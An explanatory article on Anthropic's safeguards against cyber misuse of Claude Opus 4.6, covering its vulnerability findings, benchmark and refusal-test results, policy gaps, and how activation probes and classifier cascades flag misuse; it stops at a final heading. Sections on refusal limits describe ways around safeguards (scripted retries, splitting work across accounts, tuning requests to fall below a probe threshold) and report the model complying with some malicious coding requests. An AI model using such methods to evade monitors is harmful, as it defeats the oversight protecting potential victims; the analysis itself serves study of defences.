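# Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6

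## What Claude Opus 4.6 could do and why misuse was a concern

Claude Opus 4.6 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. People use it as a chatbot and as an agent, a program that runs commands, reads files and writes software over many steps with little supervision. On the day of the release, Anthropic said the model had found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic also announced safeguards against customers who might use the same ability for attacks. The main safeguard was a set of "probes" that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. The case for these safeguards rests on the model's abilities and on how criminals and spies had already used AI models in 2025.

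### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, for example, to crash a server, read someone else's files or run code on a stranger's machine. After finding one, the attacker still needs an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. A proof of concept is a step between the two, an input that shows the flaw is real, often just by crashing the program.

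A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, contrast it with the N-day, a public vulnerability with a fix that many machines have not yet installed. Attackers target those machines during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation.

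Fuzzing is the standard automated way to look for vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and records which ones break it. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the program, so it is cheap to run for years, but it tends to miss flaws that only a very particular input would trigger.

Security professionals describe the search for vulnerabilities as dual use because a maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

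### The search through open-source code

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described the search in a blog post on the day of the release. They put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects, ordinary utilities such as the programming language Python, and the debuggers and fuzzers that a human analyst would use. They wanted to see what the model could do as any customer would receive it, so they gave it no instructions on how to use these tools and built no "harness", the surrounding software that guides a model through a specialised task.

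They limited the search mainly to memory corruption. In a language such as C, a programmer reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, and must make sure the program never writes past its end. Writing past the end overwrites adjacent memory, which often crashes the program. Sometimes an attacker can choose what gets overwritten and take control.

The limit was practical, because memory corruption leaves evidence that a machine can check. The program crashes, or a tool called an address sanitizer reports an illegal memory access even without a crash. A logic error, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, leaves the program running normally, so a person has to judge whether the behaviour is a flaw. Checking matters because language models sometimes invent bugs, and false reports already waste the time of the volunteers who maintain much open-source code.

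A crash alone did not count as a finding, since many crashes are harmless. Claude criticised its own results, removed duplicates and ranked what remained. Anthropic's security staff then validated each vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, a news report published the same day, says that either the staff or the outside researchers checked every one of the more than 500 findings.

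The combination of an automatic signal and a human check is good reason to believe that the flaws were real. The "high severity" rating is less certain, because it came from Anthropic and the researchers it had hired, and Axios described a range from flaws that could crash a system to ones that could corrupt memory. Carlini and colleagues named three of the flaws. They did not give the number of projects searched, the cost, or the number of false alarms that the validators threw out, so the figure of 500 shows that the model could find flaws in bulk but not how efficiently it did so. It also does not show how good the model was at finding logic errors, which the search mostly passed over.

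For misuse, how simple the set-up was probably matters more than the total. Nothing in the virtual machine was secret or hard to obtain, so a customer with bad intentions could have assembled much the same thing. They could also have skipped the slow work of keeping false reports from reaching volunteers, which an attacker has no reason to do.

### One flaw in detail: CGIF

The best evidence that the model reasoned about code, rather than just running a fuzzer, comes from CGIF, a small library for processing GIF images.

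GIF files use a compression method called LZW. As the compressor processes an image, it builds a table of pixel sequences. When a sequence recurs, the compressor writes the short code for its table entry instead of the whole sequence, so an image with a lot of repetition shrinks. CGIF's code assumed that the compressed data would always be smaller than the original, as it almost always is.

It fails because the table has a fixed size. When the table is full, LZW adds a special "clear" code to the output and starts a new table. The clear code takes up space but contains no image data. An image with very little repetition can fill the table so many times that the added codes make the compressed data larger than the original, and the program writes past the end of its buffer.

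A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif*, a disclosure record for an overflow of this kind, explains how the library worked out the space it needed. For an image of *n* pixels it allowed for *n* + 2 codes: one clear code at the start, one code for each pixel, and one to mark the end. If the table fills up *k* times along the way, the output can reach *n* + 2 + *k* codes, and the buffer has no room for the last *k*. (Anthropic credits that record to Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, so it may not be the February flaw. The mechanism is the same.)

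A fuzzer would struggle to find this flaw. Testers usually measure thoroughness by coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that their inputs have reached. An ordinary large image can run the code that resets the table without causing harm, so that code counts as covered. Only a long and specific run of pixels causes the overflow. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that CGIF could have had 100% line and branch coverage and still kept the flaw. To trigger it, the model had to know how LZW behaves, notice that this behaviour broke an assumption in the library, and build an image that caused the overflow. Building the image surprised the researchers more than finding the flaw did.

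In the other two examples, the model changed its approach after fuzzing and manual analysis failed. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files, it searched the project's history of changes, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the same protection. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. In OpenSC, which handles smart-card data, the model searched for functions known to be risky and found several consecutive uses of `strcat`, which joins one piece of text to another without checking that the result will fit. Existing fuzzers had seldom reached that line because many conditions had to hold first.

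Anthropic picked these three cases from more than 500 to show what language models can do that other tools cannot. The model could also use fuzzers, and the researchers did not say how many of the remaining flaws it found by fuzzing rather than by this kind of reasoning.

### Why the same skill helps an attacker

After a defender finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, report it privately, write a fix and publish a new version, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw first can use it at any point before then. Finders customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details. Carlini and colleagues doubted that such a window would remain workable given how many flaws models now discover and how quickly they discover them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that did the testing, told Axios that it was "a race between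 defenders and attackers".

Xiao and colleagues note that a patch can lead attackers to the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Anthropic's February blog post described all three of its example flaws as patched. On 20 February, Joe (2026) traced the fixes in a message on a site run by the security project Openwall. CGIF's fix was in version 0.5.1. Ghostscript's seemed to be in the project's public code, but the latest release dated from September 2025 and did not include it. So for at least two weeks after the announcement, people who relied on official releases of Ghostscript had no fix, while anyone could read the change in the public code. The model had found the Ghostscript flaw by reading an old fix and looking for what that fix had missed, which is close to what an attacker does in the patch gap.

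Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end, since they can fix bugs before new code ships. It later conceded, when writing about Mythos Preview, that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

The February blog post reported flaws and crashes but no complete attacks built on them. Working exploits still took further skill, and Anthropic did not report a leap in that ability until Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls that leap a "step-change over previous frontier models".

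### Test results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a *System Card* (2026) that reports its capability and safety tests. Unlike the blog post, the *System Card* includes a comparison with earlier models that readers can check. The scores below are the share of tasks that each model solved on a single attempt.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
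| CyberGym | 0.666 | 0.510 | 0.298 |

Cybench is a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 37 of them, and Opus 4.6 solved all 37 when given 30 attempts at each. The 30-attempt result matters for misuse because an attacker working on a private copy of some software can fail 29 times with little consequence. Against a live target, the single-attempt result is probably a better guide to the risk, since failures may alert the defenders.

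CyberGym is closer to real work. Its 1,507 tasks come from flaws previously discovered in open-source projects. The model receives a general description of a flaw and has to reproduce it, much as an attacker might use a security notice to work out how to break into unpatched machines. Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw two-thirds of the time, more than double the rate of Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also broke its challenges down by type, counting a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. The model solved all 13 challenges that involved attacking websites, all 6 in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and all 5 that involved moving through a network of several machines. It solved 16 of 18 in cryptography. Its weakest result was 5 of 7 in "pwn" challenges, which involve exploiting faulty software on a remote server. Anthropic thinks a model probably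 has to succeed consistently at pwn challenges to be of real help in attacks.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", so the tests could no longer track progress and were of little use for judging future models. "Saturated" describes the Cybench result well but the CyberGym result poorly, since a model that fails a third of the tasks leaves plenty of room to measure a better one. According to the same document, Opus 4.6 failed at many of the hardest tasks in Anthropic's own attack exercises, but it also showed abilities there that the company had expected only later and that none of its tests captured. Anthropic was releasing the model without a good measure of the upper limit of its cyber abilities, and it gave that as a reason to invest in harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

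The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, tested Opus 4.6 for one week. Working with other parts of the government, it gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone and also had it help human specialists with real tasks. The testers found a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities in both open-source and closed-source software, which CAISI committed to reporting to the maintainers. These results are the best outside corroboration of Anthropic's own findings, and they suggest that the model's ability extended to programs whose code is not public. However, they were reported through Anthropic's summary, which does not give the number of vulnerabilities or separate those the model found alone from those it found with an expert.

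### Who might misuse it, and who already had

Anthropic considered two scenarios in which such a model could do harm. In one, criminals or other non-state groups use the model. It helps low-skilled attackers hit poorly defended targets, lets a few elite attackers run many operations at once, or makes small attacks much more common. These groups are limited by the labour that attacks require, and automation removes that labour.

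The other scenario involves states with few resources. Security professionals call the most capable hacking groups, usually run or backed by a government, "advanced persistent threats". A model that could carry out very advanced operations by itself, finding new kinds of vulnerability and writing the exploits, might give a poor state the abilities of such a group and make existing groups even more dangerous. In describing this scenario, Anthropic wrote of "catastrophe-level attacks".

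Both pictures partly match real events. During 2025 Anthropic discovered and stopped criminals who were using AI models to attempt extortion, a case it labelled "vibe hacking" (after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain words and the AI writes it). This looks like the small-scale crime of the first picture. Anthropic also disrupted a campaign it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be state-sponsored espionage that AI had partly automated. The state's involvement fits the second picture, but partly automating a campaign is well short of doing the work of an elite group.

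Both cases predate Opus 4.6. They show that determined people were already willing to build attacks around AI models, and that Anthropic could catch some of these attacks. They don't show how many it missed. Anthropic concluded that the danger might change as models became more autonomous, and that it might have to reconsider its tests and safeguards.

### The missing threshold

Anthropic's main policy for dangerous capabilities is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets capability thresholds and requires a specified level of protection for any model that reaches one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied when Opus 4.6 came out, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for cyberattacks.

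Anthropic put "Cyber Operations" on a separate watch list. It defined this capability as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic promised to test for this ability, consult experts and consider restricting access, and said it would determine later where to set a threshold.

So when Opus 4.6 turned out to be good at finding zero-days, the RSP did not require any particular response. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it was adding safeguards against cyber misuse anyway, including the probes. Under the RSP, it could have released the model without them.

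Anthropic released a new version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), 19 days after the model. It sets out four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems themselves, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and the watch-list entry for them has been removed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the policy does not explain the removal. They guessed that Anthropic had come to think such risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe. If so, the change seems inconsistent with the system card from the same month, which lists catastrophe-level attacks as one of two concerns.

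Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, uses the same four categories. It gives a general reason for keeping the list short: Anthropic thinks it can build better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks. The report lists cyberattacks as a subject for the company's threat-intelligence researchers, outside the policy's priorities. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still opened with the same four thresholds, somewhat reworded.

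Anthropic has another framework besides the RSP. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic set out its plan for complying on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That plan does cover "cyber offense", and it grades models by tiers of capability. So when Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic already had a written scheme for rating how dangerous a model was in cyberattacks, though in a document written to satisfy a state law.

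## What Anthropic announced on 5 February 2026

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to protect Claude Opus 4.6 against cyber misuse, so the company chose which safeguards to build. It described them on the day of the release in the launch post for customers, the security researchers' post about the 500 flaws, and section 8.4 of the system card. The passages on safeguards are short, and their wording differs enough that someone who read only one could misunderstand what was already running.

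### The three texts side by side

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had developed "six new cybersecurity probes" to help it track different forms of potential misuse. It added that it might start blocking abuse in real time "in the near future". Of the three texts, only the launch post includes the number of probes and this hint about timing.

In the fullest account, Carlini and colleagues explained that the probes measure activations, the numbers a model computes internally, while the model generates a response. The probes were the core of a new layer of detection for the Safeguards team, which looks for misuse of Claude and responds to it. Anthropic was also updating its enforcement workflows, the steps that lead from a detection to a warning, ban or other action, to use what the probes found.

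In the system card, Anthropic added that it was acting because advanced models were becoming useful for many nontrivial security tasks. It also described the probes as "efficient", which would make detection faster.

| | Launch post | Post on the 500 flaws | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Six, already developed | New, no number | New, no number |
| Enforcement workflows | Nothing | Update under way | Nothing |
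| Wider range of responses to misuse | Nothing | Under way | Under way |
| Real-time blocking | Possible "in the near future" | Possible, no date | Possible, no date |
| Effect on legitimate work | Nothing | "will create friction" | "may create friction" |
| Help for security researchers | Nothing | Joint work on friction as it arises | Joint work on enabling defenders |

Anthropic described the probes in the past tense, so they existed on 5 February. It said it was "updating" the workflows and "expanding" the range of responses, so that work had started but had no stated end. In all three texts, it used "may" for blocking. A customer who misused the model that day might therefore set off a probe, and Anthropic might later act against the account, but Anthropic did not promise in any of the texts that a probe would stop an attack in progress.

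### What the probes added to

Anthropic was already monitoring for cyber misuse before February. *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) describes a system built around classifiers, separate Claude models that each monitored conversations in real time for one type of harm. If a classifier flagged a possible attempt to write malware, the company could add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer its answer. In a "narrow set of cases" it could stop Claude from answering at all. It could also warn users or close their accounts.

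Some cyber misuse looks innocent when each exchange is viewed alone. To detect it, Anthropic summarised individual interactions and then analysed the summaries together to see what an account was doing overall. Its investigators also looked for unusual spikes in account activity and monitored hacker forums.

Before February, Anthropic could already cut off a response in some circumstances. The new announcement seems to have raised the prospect of blocking malicious cyber traffic routinely. The probes were new, and Anthropic probably favored them because they need less computing power. It wrote in August that its classifiers had to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) without using too much computing power. A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on numbers the main model is computing anyway.

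Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under "ASL-3", a package of protections aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's Risk Report, published later that month, the package included classifiers that act in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and manual vetting of customers who want an exemption. Anthropic therefore already had a working version of the real-time blocking it said it might use against cyberattacks, including a way to let legitimate users through.

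Anthropic did not explain why it held back on cyber safeguards. One likely reason is that its policy made only the weapons protections compulsory. Another is that cyber blocks would affect many more innocent users, since testing software for weaknesses is an ordinary job, while very few customers have a good reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent.

### The admission about friction

Carlini and colleagues warned that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". The system card has the same sentence with "may" instead of "will". The launch post, which was written for customers in general, doesn't include this warning.

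"Will" was the more accurate word. Researchers and criminals make much the same requests, so an automatic system with only the request and the model's response will sometimes block a researcher, unless its designers set it so leniently that it also lets most criminals through.

Anthropic promised to work with security researchers on the problem but gave no contact point, exemption scheme or date. Carlini and colleagues wrote of addressing friction "as it arises", which suggests that Anthropic expected to start blocking before it dealt with complaints.

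### General sale, without vetting

Anthropic did not announce any vetting of customers or any restriction on who could use the model's security skills in any of the three texts. Its policy had already mentioned restricted access as something to consider for models with strong cyber abilities. Opus 4.6 went on sale the same day through Anthropic's chatbot site, all the major cloud platforms and the API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. The price was the same as the previous model's, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

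There is a reasonable case for selling the model to everyone. Anthropic argued that defenders need AI models to keep up with attackers, and much of the software most in need of checking belongs to small volunteer teams, which would be the most likely to give up if they had to apply for access. The case against is that an attacker whom Anthropic detects and bans after the misuse still has the flaw that the model found. Detection therefore works better against people who come back repeatedly than against someone who needs only one good result.

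### Did Claude Code Security restrict access?

Anthropic did limit access to Claude Code Security, a tool it introduced two weeks later, on 20 February, in *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). The tool scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. The model re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it, then rates the finding's severity and its own confidence. A developer has to approve every fix.

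Anthropic released the tool as a "limited research preview" for Enterprise and Team customers, who had to apply. Open-source maintainers could apply for free and faster access. Applicants had to agree to scan only code that their company owned and "holds all necessary rights to scan", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude*. The terms excluded code owned by or licensed from third parties, and open-source projects. This seems to conflict with the offer to open-source maintainers, who presumably signed up under different terms.

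These conditions restricted access to the tool but not to the model. Anyone Anthropic turned down could still pay to use Opus 4.6 and search any code they liked for flaws, as the researchers had done to find their 500. An attacker lost some convenience, mainly the automatic checking and the dashboard, but the preview did very little to prevent misuse.

Logan Graham, the head of the research team, presented the tool as a way to give defenders an advantage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, reported that he said attackers were also using AI to find weaknesses faster than ever, so Anthropic was investing in ways to detect malicious use. Graham gave no results from the probes and no date for blocking.

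Anthropic loosened the restrictions on the tool over time. It renamed the product after hundreds of organisations had tried the preview. *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a version that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, a later model on general sale. According to Anthropic's later product page, *Claude Security*, the scanning model is Claude Mythos and the beta is open to Enterprise customers.

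### The layer beneath: refusals

Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests itself, before any probe or ban applies. Anthropic published test results for these refusals but not for the probes.

In the simplest test in the system card, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 150 malicious coding requests that its usage policy prohibits, and the coding tools needed to carry them out. The model refused 149. Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused all 150, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%. Anthropic considers the test useful only for catching a sudden deterioration, since every recent model does well on it. Anthropic did not describe the one request that Opus 4.6 accepted.

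A second test took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, and was considerably harder. It used two sets of prompts:

- 49 malicious prompts, such as requests to create malware, to write code for flooding a website with traffic until it fails, or to build software for monitoring someone without consent.
- 61 prompts that were either dual use or entirely benign, such as requests to run tools that map a network, to test a website for vulnerabilities, or to analyse data from a penetration test (an authorised practice attack).

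Anthropic ran each prompt 10 times, for 490 malicious runs and 610 permitted ones. It first tested the models on their own, then repeated the tests with two additions. One was Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model, with some extra guidance. The other was a reminder, attached to every file the model opened, to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | Malicious: refused, model alone | Malicious: refused, with instructions | Permitted: helped, model alone | Permitted: helped, with instructions |
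|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

For Opus 4.6, the instructions cut the number of malicious runs it failed to refuse from about 82 to 2, and its failures on permitted work from about 50 runs to about 27. Both rates improved for all four models, so the instructions probably helped the models tell the two kinds of request apart. Added caution alone should have made them help less often with permitted work.

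Anthropic applies both additions in Claude Code, but developers who use the model through the API write their own system prompts. For an attacker who builds a custom agent, the first column is probably the better estimate. It shows that Opus 4.6 complied in about one in six malicious runs.

The table also complicates Anthropic's claim in the launch post that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model. Even before any blocking began, Opus 4.6 helped with security work in Claude Code less often than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did, with or without the instructions. Anthropic called the gap with Opus 4.5 minor, which is fair, since it is about one percentage point.

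Later models do not refuse harmful requests much more reliably. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) published results from an enlarged version of the Claude Code test, with 61 harmful and 61 permitted requests, on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the harmful requests, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%. The prompts had changed since February, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. However, Haiku 4.5 scored 69.39% on the old version and 66.6% on the new one, which suggests that the two were about equally difficult. If so, the leading Opus model in the autumn was no better at refusing harmful cyber requests than Opus 4.6 had been in February.

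### What refusal tests leave out

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If a model refuses a request with probability *r* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *r*ⁿ. At the 83.2% refusal rate of the model alone, four attempts give slightly better than even odds. At 99.59%, reaching the same odds takes about 170 attempts, which would be tedious by hand but easy to script.

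However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. The 82 or so failures could have come from eight prompts that worked every time or from a small weakness spread across all 49 prompts, and Anthropic published only the totals. The first would be worse, because an attacker who found a wording that works could keep using it. Neither calculation allows for an attacker who adjusts each request after a refusal, and none of the coding tests simulated one.

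Anthropic did test disguised requests in other evaluations reported in the system card. It generated 5,000 harmful prompts for each of 14 policy areas and rewrote them to make the intent less explicit. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response 99.18% of the time, compared with 99.64% on the standard, undisguised prompts. Anthropic also ran nearly 1,000 longer conversations across ten areas of risk, including cyber harm, with an AI model playing a user who pursues a harmful goal over several messages. In one, the simulated user kept steering a security discussion towards exploitation after a refusal, and Opus 4.6 pointed out that each message was the same request with a new justification.

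These results are good evidence that light disguise and simple persistence often fail, but weaker evidence about someone who plans the conversation so that no harmful request ever appears in it. The model's handling of ambiguous questions gives some reason for concern about that kind of misuse. Anthropic reviewed about 700 exchanges involving such questions and found that Opus 4.6 tended to take technical questions at face value and sometimes gave details before it had understood what the user wanted. When asked about machining a part related to firearms, for example, it began with general advice on milling aluminium, whereas Opus 4.5 had immediately raised the subject of firearms. The information was high-level and easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic responded by adjusting the system prompt on its chatbot site, but this change also does not reach customers who use the API.

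The same trait makes the model more pleasant for honest users. When Anthropic added long personal justifications to harmless questions, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them, in part because it treated an elaborate back story as a possible trick. Opus 4.6 focused on the information requested and refused 0.04%. This helps a penetration tester who explains the job in detail, but it may also help an attacker who invents a job, provided the request itself looks harmless.

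The test's most fundamental limit is how Anthropic scores the permitted prompts. When a user asks Claude to check a website for vulnerabilities, Anthropic counts helping as the right answer because this is normal security work, but Claude usually can't verify that the user has the owner's permission. Even a model that scored 100% on both halves of the test would therefore help an attacker who kept to requests of this kind, split a job across several conversations or accounts, and did the plainly criminal part without Claude.

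Catching them requires information about what an account does over days or weeks, which the account-level summaries that Anthropic described in August 2025 were meant to supply. None of the February texts explains how the new probes and the older summaries work together, or whether a series of weak signals from the probes could together justify action.

### What Anthropic did not disclose

Carlini and colleagues called the changes "a meaningful step forward in our ability to prevent misuse". Nobody outside the company could check this, because the three texts leave out most of what a check would need:

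- **What each probe looks for.** "Different forms of potential misuse" is the only description of how the six divide the work. They might correspond to types of activity, such as writing malware or scanning networks, or to something else.
- **Error rates.** Anthropic gave neither the share of misuse that the probes miss nor the share of legitimate work that they flag. It had just warned researchers about friction, and the second number would have told them how much to expect.
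- **Thresholds.** A probe produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Anthropic did not give the cut-off or indicate whether a ban would require a higher score than a closer look.
- **Who reviews a flag.** In August 2025 Anthropic described its enforcement in general as a mixture of automated systems and human review. The February texts name the Safeguards team, but not whether a person reads a flagged conversation before the company acts, or how a customer could contest the result.
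- **The other new responses.** Anthropic said it was widening the range of actions it takes against misuse, and blocking is the only example it gave.
- **Coverage.** The texts do not specify whether the probes monitored customers on every cloud platform, or only those who came to Anthropic directly.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an attacker who knew the targets and thresholds could revise a request until it scored just below a threshold. Overall error rates would be much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic published comparable figures for a different safeguard in the same system card, reporting how much its classifiers reduce successful prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file that an agent reads.

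Two outside testers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, examined Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic said their work covered the model's abilities related to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, its possible misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not list the cyber probes among the subjects examined.

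## How a probe detects misuse

Anthropic has not published the design of the cyber probes it announced with Claude Opus 4.6, but two papers from January 2026 explain the general technique. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect cyber misuse of Gemini. The papers report how well two such probes performed, but neither covers the system that guards Opus 4.6.

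The Opus 4.6 probes are probably closer to Anthropic's weapons probes than to Google's. The two Anthropic systems appeared a month apart, and both measure activations while the model writes its response. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also describes that later model's cyber probes as similar to Anthropic's weapons classifiers. This evidence is indirect, and the error rates below are not for Opus 4.6.

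### From activations to a score

A language model processes text one token at a time. For each token, it performs calculations in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. These activations encode what the model has computed so far about the text, such as its language and subject, and the next layer uses them as input.

A probe is a small classifier that also takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

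p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the list of activations for one token, and W is a list of weights of the same length. Wᵀψ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 3 becomes 0.95 and a total of −3 becomes 0.05. The result, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful.

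Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, −0.5 and 2, with b = −4. The total would be 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 4 = −0.5, and p would be about 0.38. A real probe does the same calculation with many more numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of the model into one long list. Using fewer layers gave consistently worse results. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer halfway through the model. This gave the probe less information, but it let them save the activations to disk and test new designs quickly.

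### Training on labelled examples

To set the probe's weights, researchers collect text that they have labelled harmful or harmless, run it through the language model and record the activations. A training program then adjusts W and b, without changing the language model, until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low.

Anthropic generates much of its training text from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A larger classifier graded each exchange, and the probe learned to reproduce the grades. Using more than a quarter of the available examples did not improve the probe.

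Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might begin with the same innocent paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, even though it is harmless in both conversations, because half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful".

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by making some tokens count more than others in training. If z̄ₜ is the score at token t before the sigmoid (averaged in a way explained below), the weight of that token is

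wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on high scores. They set τ to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the innocent paragraph low at almost no penalty, even in a conversation that later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalised, which suits a system where one flag stops the rest of the response.

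### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single token can score high by accident. The word "payload" might do so in an article about satellites, because it also means the harmful part of a piece of malware. To keep one stray token from causing a flag, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8. On its own, that one token would give a probability above 99.9%, but averaging all 16 scores gives −3.25, a probability of about 4%. If all 16 tokens score a moderate 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%, so sustained evidence still raises an alarm.

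In live use, the system replaces this with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average. The effect is similar, but the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of 16.

Removing either the averaging or the weighted training roughly tripled the attack success rate, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of that month's research. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Longer windows did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages.

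### The threshold and the cascade

A low threshold catches more misuse but also wrongly flags more legitimate work (false positives). For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by assigning a weight to each kind of error: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. They had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it after finding that far too many got through. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they also shift errors toward security workers, because wrongly flagging a security question counts only 1/25 as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary request.

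Probes alone are usually too inaccurate for automatic blocking. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model they tested found 55%. They concluded that neither should be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. The probe caught far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be intolerable for blocking but may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look.

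In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that uses more. In Anthropic's version, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score exceeds the threshold, a larger classifier, made by retraining the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. If the probe wrongly flags an innocent exchange, the second check uses some extra compute, but the user notices nothing unless the combined score is also high.

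Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, these scores were less correlated than the scores of two classifiers that both read the text.

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Scores in between are inconclusive, so a language model classifies those requests. The probe can therefore flag a request by itself, which Anthropic's probe cannot do.

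### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

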